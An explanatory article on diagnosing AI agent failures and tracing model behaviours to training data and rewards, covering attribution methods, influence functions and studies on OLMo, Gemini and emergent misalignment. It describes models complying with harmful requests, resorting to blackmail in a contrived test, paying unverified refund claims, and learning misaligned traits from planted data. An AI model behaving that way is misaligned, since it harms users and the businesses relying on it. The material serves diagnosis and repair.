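These results come from GPT-4o, which was already an old model in 2026, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores. Without the correct answer, the navigating agent's step accuracy falls to 26.1%. The refund shop would usually have the correct answer, because its ledger and policy together establish what should have happened.

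### Replay with edited inputs

Engineers can read a trace to find a possible cause, then test it by changing that part of the trace and replaying the run, as the shop's engineers did when they deleted the customer's sentence. Anthropic has used the same method on transcripts of its 2026 incidents.

In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the navigating agent selects up to three suspect steps and predicts what each would have produced without the mistake. The software then replays the run to a suspect step and edits that step's input to help the system avoid the mistake. If the next three steps match the prediction and the original fault doesn't recur, the suspect step is more likely to have caused the failure.

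Replay added only three percentage points to step accuracy and less than one to component accuracy. One likely reason is that it can only test suspected faults that the agent has already identified. The test is also weaker than the formal definition, because it checks whether the next three steps improve, not whether the task succeeds. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because many failures came from flaws in a system's design, so even a good correction might not have made the whole task succeed, and because longer replays introduced more random variation.

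A 2025 method called FAMAS repeats the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAMAS found the step at fault in 41% of Who&When's long runs, the best result among the nine methods compared, but in only 24% of the short runs. It used about 432,000 tokens per long run, nearly eight times as many as the paper's own method.

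Any real replay needs the original inputs and a working copy of the environment. The shop would have to replace its refund tool with a simulated one, or every replay might pay the customer again. Several methods avoid these requirements by having a language model predict what would have happened. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether a small repair at each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure. This needs only a trace, but the prediction has not been tested on the system itself.

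### Causal graphs and trained locators

A trace lists steps in the order they happened, but an error at step 60 may come from something an agent wrote at step 12. Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, first turns the trace into a graph of these connections. A language model divides the run into subtasks, summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that used one another's results. It also describes what success would have meant for each subtask.

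CHIEF then works backwards from the end of the run, comparing each subtask with its description and narrowing the search from subtask to agent to step. Next, it rules out candidates that only passed on an earlier error and those whose errors a later step corrected. When agents get stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner kept giving the same order despite repeated errors, and to the agent carrying out the orders if that agent still failed after the planner tried new approaches.

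Wang and colleagues report that CHIEF found the correct step in 52% of Who&When's short runs and 29% of its long ones when it was given the correct answer to the task. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran CHIEF with two other language models, and it found the correct step in only 37% and 41% of short runs and 14% and 10% of long ones. The method may depend heavily on the model that builds the graph. Wang and colleagues warn that a false link in the graph can lead to a false diagnosis.

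In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller network for the task. Their system converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network then scores each step using the other steps as context, with a slight preference for early ones. To train it, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write about 4,200 failed runs with known errors. StepFinder identifies the faulty step in 30% of short runs and 23% of long ones. It takes about 0.6 seconds for a short run, roughly a fifth of the time taken by the fastest language-model method in their comparison.

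StepFinder's shortlist is more useful than its first choice. With settings tuned for this purpose, its three highest-scoring steps include the faulty one in 65% of short runs and 35% of long ones. Checking three steps instead of fifty saves an engineer a lot of time, even if the faulty step is sometimes not among them.

AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to find faults. Its developers labelled its training data by replaying failed runs with corrections and by inserting faults at known steps. Inserting faults gives reliable labels easily, but these faults may not resemble those that agents make themselves. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AgenTracer found the faulty step in 43% of Who&When's short runs and 21% of its long ones when given the correct answer to each task.

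The ranking can change on other data. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, tested trained locators on a benchmark called TracerTraj. AgenTracer found the correct step in 22% of cases, StepFinder in 53%, and their own network, ASCon, in 63%. StepFinder's score is far above both of its scores on Who&When. Companies should therefore test a locator on their own failed runs before using it.

### What missing inputs cost

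The Who&When benchmark, which researchers have used to test most of these methods, records what the agents wrote but omits much of what they received, such as each agent's exact prompt and the part of the history it could see. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures in the benchmark and concluded that developers could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of them from the outputs alone. Those failures still have official labels, so some of the labels may be little better than informed guesses.

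Chen and colleagues measured the loss directly by removing information from the TraceElephant traces and running the navigating agent again. In the table, "system description" covers the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code.

| Information in the trace | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No system description | 0.57 | 0.23 |
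| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Step accuracy rises from 0.17 with outputs only to 0.30 with a full record, a gain of 76%, which is the paper's headline figure. Measured from the full record, the loss is about 43%. Accuracy falls by a similar proportion, from 0.28 to 0.16, for the method that reads the whole trace at once.

Component accuracy falls by only 18%, probably because an agent's role is often enough to identify it as the source of the error. If the final answer contains a wrong fact from the web, the search agent is an obvious candidate. Finding the faulty step takes more information. If the search agent reports the wrong opening hours for a museum, an engineer with only the outputs may not be able to tell whether the planner asked about the wrong museum or the search agent misread the right page. The search agent's inputs would show which happened.

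The full inputs and system description raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, and replay then raised it by another three. On this evidence, a company with a limited budget should store complete inputs before it builds a replay system, which would need those inputs anyway.

### Using the result to choose training data

Automatic attribution has improved a great deal since 2025, when Zhang and colleagues' best method found the correct step in 14% of Who&When cases. Much of the improvement comes from better language models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find the error. The models were correct in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones.

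More elaborate methods do about as well. Liao and colleagues reach 50% on short runs and 33% on long ones without knowing the correct answer. CoLFA, a method from Luo and colleagues, starts from the final result and traces back through handoffs between agents and through recurring distinctive numbers or names. The language model then reads the connected steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. With the correct answer supplied, CoLFA finds the faulty step in 45% to 47% of all Who&When runs, depending on the language model, and uses fewer tokens than any method Luo and colleagues compared it with.

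Results are much worse on LongRCA, where half the runs continue for 48 steps or more after the decisive error. CoLFA finds the correct step in 22% to 24% of these runs. Zhang and colleagues, who built LongRCA, reach 24% with their own method, compared with 13% for the best of the five earlier methods they tested.

Fault location may improve further. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of seven small language models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe located the error in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods. The models' activations therefore contain information about the error that is missing from their written answers. But Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on labelled examples from the benchmark, so some of the probes' success may come from regularities in it.

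Step accuracy this low is a serious problem for retraining. Suppose a developer runs a locator on 1,000 long failures and trains the model to act differently at every step the locator flags. At 24% accuracy, about 760 of the training examples would target the wrong step. Some would be near misses, since the LongRCA method lands within five steps of the official answer 37% of the time. Others would penalise sound actions. In the headphones case, a locator might flag the call to the refund tool instead of the agent's acceptance of an unchecked claim. Training on that example could make the agent less likely to issue any refund.

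More data would not necessarily cancel out attribution mistakes, because they are not random. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, attribution was correct for 8% of errors in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. An automatic pipeline would therefore collect many correctly attributed examples of late errors and very few of early ones, even though early errors caused most of Magentic-One's failures.

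These benchmarks also don't test whether a locator can recognise a failure that calls for no retraining. LongRCA excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure, and a valid answer must name a recorded role and a recorded step. If a developer used such a locator on a Claude Code session from early April 2026 in which Claude was forgetful, the locator would have to attribute the failure to something in the session. The pipeline would then produce training data for Claude from a failure caused by a bug in Anthropic's software.

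Locators are safer as aids to human investigators. They identify the faulty component more reliably than the faulty step, which helps a team decide who should investigate, and a shortlist like StepFinder's leaves investigators less to read. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their attributions lead to effective repairs, by correcting the named steps and rerunning the tasks. Until such tests exist, developers would be wise to confirm each step by replay or human review before training on it.

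## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

In the fully recorded refund case, the shop's engineers found the source of the agent's habit by reading its fine-tuning data. They knew from the replay what to look for, and the several hundred transcripts of staff honouring customers' claims were easy to find. Often there is too much data to read, or the examples that produced a habit do not resemble it. Engineers can then use training data attribution to rank the examples by their estimated effect on the behaviour, and remove or correct those with the largest effect.

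### The ideal test

The contribution of a set of examples S has a simple definition. Train the model again without S, keep everything else the same, and compare the results:

contribution of S = B(trained on everything) − B(trained on everything except S)

Here B measures the behaviour, such as the share of test conversations in which the agent pays on an unverified claim. If that share falls from 70% to 10%, S contributed 60 percentage points.

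*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes removing an example and retraining as the gold standard, but infeasible to do for every example. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a dataset of 378,341 examples. Testing them one at a time would take more than 1,000 years if each retraining took a day. The results would also be too noisy to show the effect of a single example. When Xiao and Aranguri removed thousands of examples at random and retrained, the rate of the harmful behaviour they were measuring ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, compared with 7.6% for the full dataset.

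Testing examples one at a time can also miss the cause. If 300 transcripts teach the same habit, removing one leaves 299, so each transcript looks harmless. This is Minsky's difficulty again, because the credit belongs to the group rather than to any single transcript. Testing every group is infeasible because n examples form 2ⁿ groups. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers retrain on random subsets and infer each example's contribution from the differences between the resulting models, but this can mean training thousands of models.

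### Influence functions

An influence function uses calculus to estimate, without retraining, how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation.

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, which is high when the model gives that example's answer a low probability. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε:

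θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, this means

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to choose a query q, which is an instance of the behaviour to explain, such as the agent's message approving the refund. By the chain rule, the loss on q changes at the rate

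−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is the influence of z on q. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the example pushes the weights, and ∇L(q) describes how sensitive the loss on q is to each weight. The superscript ᵀ turns ∇L(q) from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ reduces the change in the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data constrains the weights there, and allows a larger change where the loss is flatter. If the result is negative, giving z more weight in training lowers the loss on q, so z made the behaviour more likely. Some papers use the opposite sign. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

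A toy case compares the estimate with actual retraining. The model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For the example 9, the gradient is θ − z = −5, and H is 1, so dθ̂/dε = 5. Removing the 9 means ε = −1/3, so the predicted new value is 4 − 5/3, or about 2.33, whereas retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

The approximation gets the direction of the change right but gives only two-thirds of its true size, because it extends a straight line from a point where the 9 is still in the data. In this simple problem, the shortfall equals the share of the data removed, so it is negligible for one example in 10,000 but 25% for a quarter of the dataset.

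The errors are larger for language models because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore checks its estimates against roughly what would happen if someone trained the finished model a little further with the example reweighted, while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs. An estimate can do well on that test and still poorly predict the result of retraining from scratch.

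### How EK-FAC makes the calculation possible

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 7 billion × 7 billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 98 million terabytes, so nobody computes H directly. Researchers usually approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC begins by ignoring interactions between layers of the network, which leaves a separate block of H for each layer. These blocks are still too big. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has about 280 trillion entries. The gradient for such a layer is a product of the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, which lets it replace the block with two tables of 4,096 by 4,096. One records how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for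 the error signals. Together they have 34 million entries, and inverting them gives the inverse of the block.

Inputs and error signals are not independent, so the two tables give a wrong estimate of the loss's curvature in some directions. EK-FAC keeps the directions from the tables but remeasures the curvature along each one using a sample of training data, a step called the eigenvalue correction. Engineers do this preparation once per model. After that, each training example needs its own gradient, which takes about as much computing as training on that example once.

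*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* introduced this use of EK-FAC and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It covers only pre-trained models, so its results can suggest why a model could produce a response before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. Reducing the computation further lowers accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out a small model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, cut the time per comparison by a quarter but lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

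### Cheaper methods

The crudest shortcut is to drop H and compare the gradients of z and q directly. LESS, a popular method, does this with compressed gradients from a small add-on to the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25, a keyword-search formula, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

Keyword search does well partly because influence functions often pick out shared wording too. Kowal and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. The violence was the behaviour to be explained, but standard influence functions led to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

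Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a model's units produce as it processes text. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. If engineers can find that direction, they can score each training example by how closely its activations align with it.

Xiao and Aranguri find the direction from a prompt that the model answers differently after training. They feed both the old and the new answer to the earlier version of the model, then subtract the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one. Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, so they can subtract the activations for these in the same way. The score is the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

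Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, the kind of classifier that Zheng and colleagues used to locate faulty steps. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee asked a model to write responses that strongly displayed a behaviour and others that strongly avoided it. They trained a probe to separate the two kinds, then scored every training document along the direction the probe learned.

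Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, combines a direction of this kind with the influence function. Instead of measuring how an example affects the loss on one particular answer, it measures the effect on how strongly the model's activations point along a concept vector v, such as one for "evil". Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula. If they drop H and the terms that connect the weights to the activations, what remains is approximately

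vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a(x, y) is the activation for prompt x with the training response y, and y′ is what the model would have written anyway. They can also drop y′ and keep only vᵀa(x, y). On 1,000 examples the full method took 1,170 seconds, the version with y′ took 142, and the version without it took 57. The full method's time excludes calculating the inverse Hessian. The fastest version has an obvious weakness, since an example may express a concept strongly but teach the model nothing it did not already do.

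Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use representation gradients, which describe how a model's activations would have to change to make a response more likely. They summarise each example by joining two lists of numbers: the activations at the last token of the prompt and the representation gradient at the first token of the response. They then rank training examples by how similar their summaries are to that of the bad output. To test the method, they mixed a small harmful dataset into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the 100 top-ranked examples, 98% to 100% were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for LESS and 6% to 23% for standard influence functions. Planted data tends to look very different from the data around it, so it is easier to find than the causes of a habit that arose by accident.

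The easiest method to understand is a language-model judge. Engineers describe the behaviour to a separate model and ask it to score how likely each training example is to encourage that behaviour, which requires no access to the trained model's weights. The judge can spot a transcript in which staff honour an unverified claim, but it cannot detect an example that influences the trained model in a way no reader would expect.

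### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri provide the best evidence that attribution can guide a repair, because they studied a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed this family of language models, has published the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Near the end of its training, OLMo 2 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. Twenty language models wrote the responses, GPT-4o graded them, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one.

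Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most of them, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Safety tests that use harmful requests without such instructions would miss this. The model complied 7.6% of the time on 120 real user prompts of this type, with 100 responses to each.

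Xiao and Aranguri found the direction for this behaviour by averaging the activation differences for 150 other prompts that triggered it. When they added this vector to the earlier model's activations, that model also complied in up to 29% of responses, but only if the formatting instruction was present. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs, changed the top-ranked ones and retrained from the checkpoint saved before DPO. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after each change. "Swapped" means they exchanged the preferred and rejected responses.

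| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activation differences | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%. Swapping works because many of the pairs had their labels reversed, with compliance preferred to refusal. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study, summarises five top-ranked pairs, all with this error. In one, the user requested a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the preferred response contained the poem.

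The advantage of activation differences depends on how much data the engineers change. Removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the judge reduced the rate of harmful behaviour to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% when activation differences were used to choose them. Swapping pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68% and raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 7% to 11%. Swapping 30,000 pairs at random reduced the harmful behaviour by about a third, so some of the 78% reduction did not come from finding the right pairs.

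The largest reduction came from removing data according to which model wrote it. Responses from some of the twenty models were greatly over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the worst four models and retrained, which cut the rate of harmful responses by 85%, to 1.2%, with no loss in mathematics. In this variant, they scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 prompts instead of by the average. They could remove data by model only because the training record listed which model wrote each response.

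Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activation differences, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the work of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri wrote 8,000 candidates and ran each one 100 times on each of two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction, so they had to generate and score 3.2 million responses. They tested only one behaviour in one family of models, since few other developers release the necessary data.

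### Finding planted misconduct and cleaning real data

Kowal and colleagues tested more behaviours, but mostly on data in which bad examples had been planted. Fine-tuning a model on examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets in which half the examples were good and half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained models for traits such as "evil".

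Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait. Training on only the most influential 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on everything; with insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1% to about 10%. Concept Influence did best on this trait for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The faster versions were often nearly as good when the bad examples resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice. They were less reliable on the arithmetic dataset, where wrong sums do not look evil even if training on many of them makes a model more so. The fastest version sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples in that dataset at all.

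They also tested a real dataset, OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote and which contains about 2–3% toxic material. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the fastest method rated safest still brought the instruction score to 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. This result is impressive, but it came from discarding 95% of the data, and the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training, so some of the benefit may have come from training less.

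### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with a chatbot's ordinary habits but did not get it. They worked with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a successor to OLMo 2. To make repeated retraining practical, they scaled down its fine-tuning by training a small add-on to the model on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the full dataset. They started from a checkpoint taken after mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning.

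They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

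For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, activation differences, probes and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

Only refusal clearly responded to the removal of training examples. For the other six behaviours, removing the top 10% generally did no better than removing examples at random, and removing 25% helped little. For example, only about 0.2% of the documents contained anything like the phrase "your feelings are valid", yet the model used it just as often after any of the methods had removed 10% of the data. Removing the examples picked by a probe seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but the fine-tuning had probably failed, because that retrained model resembled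 the untuned one in all its other behaviours as well.

In a second experiment, Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although formatting and validating feelings were weaker. A model can apparently learn to lean liberal from programming exercises alone. Refusal came back when they added the examples their judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, which is good evidence that those examples teach it.

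Rosser and Lee also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold as often as before. This finding is less secure than the others because another researcher, in a quick replication done with Claude, found that removing bold type from the right data reduced the model's use of it. The researcher also found much more bold text in the model's output before fine-tuning than Rosser and Lee had, but warned that the replication might contain mistakes.

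Faulty attribution methods could explain these results, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on a problem they had planted themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
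|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

Most of the methods worked in the planted test, and those that take little compute beat EK-FAC, which did little better than chance. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than activation differences did, but left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore a poor guide to how well the retrained model will behave. The planted test was much easier than the real one, because the bad examples came from a separate source on a single subject and each method removed half the data instead of a tenth or a quarter.

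Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread across nearly all the examples, so that no small set is responsible. Or the model may already have them before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant-like character acquired in mid-training, and almost any assistant data will then bring them out. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3 because its mid-training included 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Also, when they gave the mid-trained model the opening of an answer and let it continue, it showed most of the behaviours without any fine-tuning.

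That test suggested that fine-tuning had taught only two of the seven behaviours, refusal and validating feelings. Filtering removed refusal but not validating feelings, so Rosser and Lee's explanation is incomplete. They then repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, when the model could not yet act as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly for validating feelings, which fits their explanation.

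The study's main weakness is its reduced training. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a test for usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Models that scored low on the seven behaviours often scored low on this test too, so the behaviour scores partly reflect how well a model acts as an assistant in general. The team also chose the behaviours by hand, and most are matters of style.

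One reader called the post's title mildly misleading because much work on data filtering concerns pre-training. The team agreed that its results have no bearing on filtering at that stage. The title is also too broad for fine-tuning, because filtering worked for refusal and for the planted data. A fairer summary would be that filtering does little against habits that many kinds of data can produce.

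### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a similar failure in Gemini. It studies several traits, including doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 data. The traits persisted when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the OLMo data.

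The team then looked for the prompts responsible and found 734 where an answer mentioned a date and 540 where an answer involved role-play. When it used OLMo's answers for the date prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the confusion about dates disappeared. Doing the same for the role-play prompts got rid of the blackmail. But deleting those prompts had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to teach the trait. Google DeepMind points out that attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a little data, which is close to zero whenever any large enough part of the data can produce the behaviour.

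Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting training examples with rewriting them. They used EK-FAC to estimate which 2.5% of fine-tuning examples most influenced whether a model admits that it cannot answer a question. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in these examples to decline the question made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer anyway made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they were poor predictors of what deletion would do.

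Rewriting can overcorrect a behaviour. When Luo and colleagues applied the method to safety refusals in OLMo 2, one version raised the score on a set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88 but lowered the score on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 0.52 to 0.25.

In the refund case, the engineers added the missing approval checks to the transcripts instead of deleting them. These results suggest that this was the better repair. The corrected transcripts show the model what to do when a customer mentions an approval. Deleting the originals would have left it with no such example, and it might have learned from other data to give in to the customer.

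### What each method needs

All of these methods need the training data. They differ in what else the developer must have kept.

| Method | Needed besides the training data |
|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | The checkpoint from before the stage in question, the configuration and the training code |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | The trained weights and the loss used in training |
| Concept Influence | The same, plus a vector for the concept |
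| Representation gradients | The trained weights |
| Activation differences | Checkpoints from before and after the stage |
| Probe | One set of weights and examples of the behaviour |
| Language-model judge | A description of the behaviour |

The first row matters whichever method produces the ranking, because only retraining can confirm that ranking. A developer who kept the data but not the earlier checkpoint can still list suspect examples, but to test them they would have to repeat the earlier stages of training or start from a different model. If the data is incomplete, or the behaviour came from rewards rather than examples, a method will still produce a ranking, but the real cause may not be in it.

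Few people outside the developer can use most of these methods. The Jinesis AI Lab, which uses influence functions to study harmful outputs, says the functions require models with open training data, such as OLMo and Nemotron 3. Most companies that publish their models' weights, including DeepSeek and Meta with its Llama models, do not publish the training data. Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT have neither the weights nor the data.

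Our shop is in that position if it rents its model from a provider, but it does have its own fine-tuning data. Its engineers can first run the same test conversations on the provider's model without the shop's fine-tuning. If that model also pays on unverified claims, the shop's transcripts are not the only cause. If it declines, the transcripts are the likely cause, and a language-model judge can search them. Scoring 5,000 transcripts would cost about $7 at the price Xiao and Aranguri paid. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the shop can then correct the transcripts, fine-tune the original model again and check whether the behaviour stops.

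The shop could also fine-tune an open model on the same transcripts and apply the other methods to it. This can show that the transcripts can teach the habit, but a different model may learn something else from them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that patterns of influence vary a lot even between models of different sizes.

If the habit comes from the provider's own training, the shop can compare dated versions of the model to find out when the habit appeared, and send the provider its test conversations. The provider has to do the rest of the tracing. If it reports that particular data caused the habit, the shop should ask whether a second method gave the same result and whether anyone retrained the model to check. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith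 could try several methods and report only the one that gives the answer they want.

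## Tracing a behaviour to the rewards used in training

Training data attribution needs a fixed set of examples to rank, and reinforcement learning does not start with one. The developer supplies tasks and reward signals, and the model produces its own training examples by attempting the tasks. If the shop's agent had learned through reinforcement learning to pay claims on a customer's word, the engineers would find no transcripts of staff paying such claims. They would have to look for the cause in the rewards, the tasks and the agent's attempts (called rollouts).

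### Training data that depends on the model

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times. A common algorithm called GRPO then compares each rollout's reward with those of the others on the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward on the task) / standard deviation of rewards on the task

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then produces the next round's rollouts. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model, which standard attribution methods do not account for.

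Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, uses a learner with only two actions to show the difficulty. Suppose the refund agent starts out equally likely to pay on the customer's word or check for an approval. A badly designed reward gives one point for paying and nothing for checking. Rege's learning rule raises the log-odds of a rewarded action, ln(p/(1 − p)), by η/p, where p is the action's probability and η is the learning rate. If η = 0.5 and the agent pays in the first two rounds, its chance of paying rises from 50% to 73% and then to 84%.

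The engineers can calculate the first round's contribution in two ways. The first is to cancel that round's update and train on the second round exactly as recorded. The agent's final chance of paying is then 73%, so the first round contributed 11 percentage points. But without the first update, the agent would have been less likely to pay in the second round, and so less likely to earn the reward again. The second way accounts for this by averaging over what the agent might do in the second round. Its final chance of paying is then 81.3% with the first update and 61.6% without it, a contribution of about 20 points.

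Engineers usually care about the result of the second calculation, but Rege proves that recorded data does not always determine it. In one of Rege's examples, the two calculations give results with opposite signs. Recorded data is sufficient in some simpler cases, where the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions and the engineers know the probability of each action. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates a rollout's influence across several later rounds and uses the estimates to filter rollouts. It calls earlier methods for reinforcement learning local and heuristic.

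Developers investigating a real model usually ask the easier question of which reward signal favoured the behaviour. To answer it, they need saved rollouts with the score from each signal stored separately. If the training software kept only the total score, they can see that training favoured the behaviour but not which signal was responsible. If the software discarded the rollouts, they can generate new ones from old checkpoints, provided they also kept the tasks and the software that computed the rewards.

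### From a behaviour to a reward signal

The search begins by measuring how often the behaviour occurs at successive checkpoints, to find out when it increased. The engineers then divide the rollouts from that period into those that show the behaviour and those that do not, and compare their scores on each signal:

uplift = mean score of rollouts with the behaviour − mean score of rollouts without it, on the same task

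Comparing rollouts within a task matters because tasks differ. A request for a fairy tale produces more goblins than a request for tax advice and may also score higher for unrelated reasons. Algorithms such as GRPO also compare rollouts within a task, so a signal with positive uplift pushes the model towards the behaviour. Finally, the engineers check whether the behaviour has spread to conditions where that signal did not apply.

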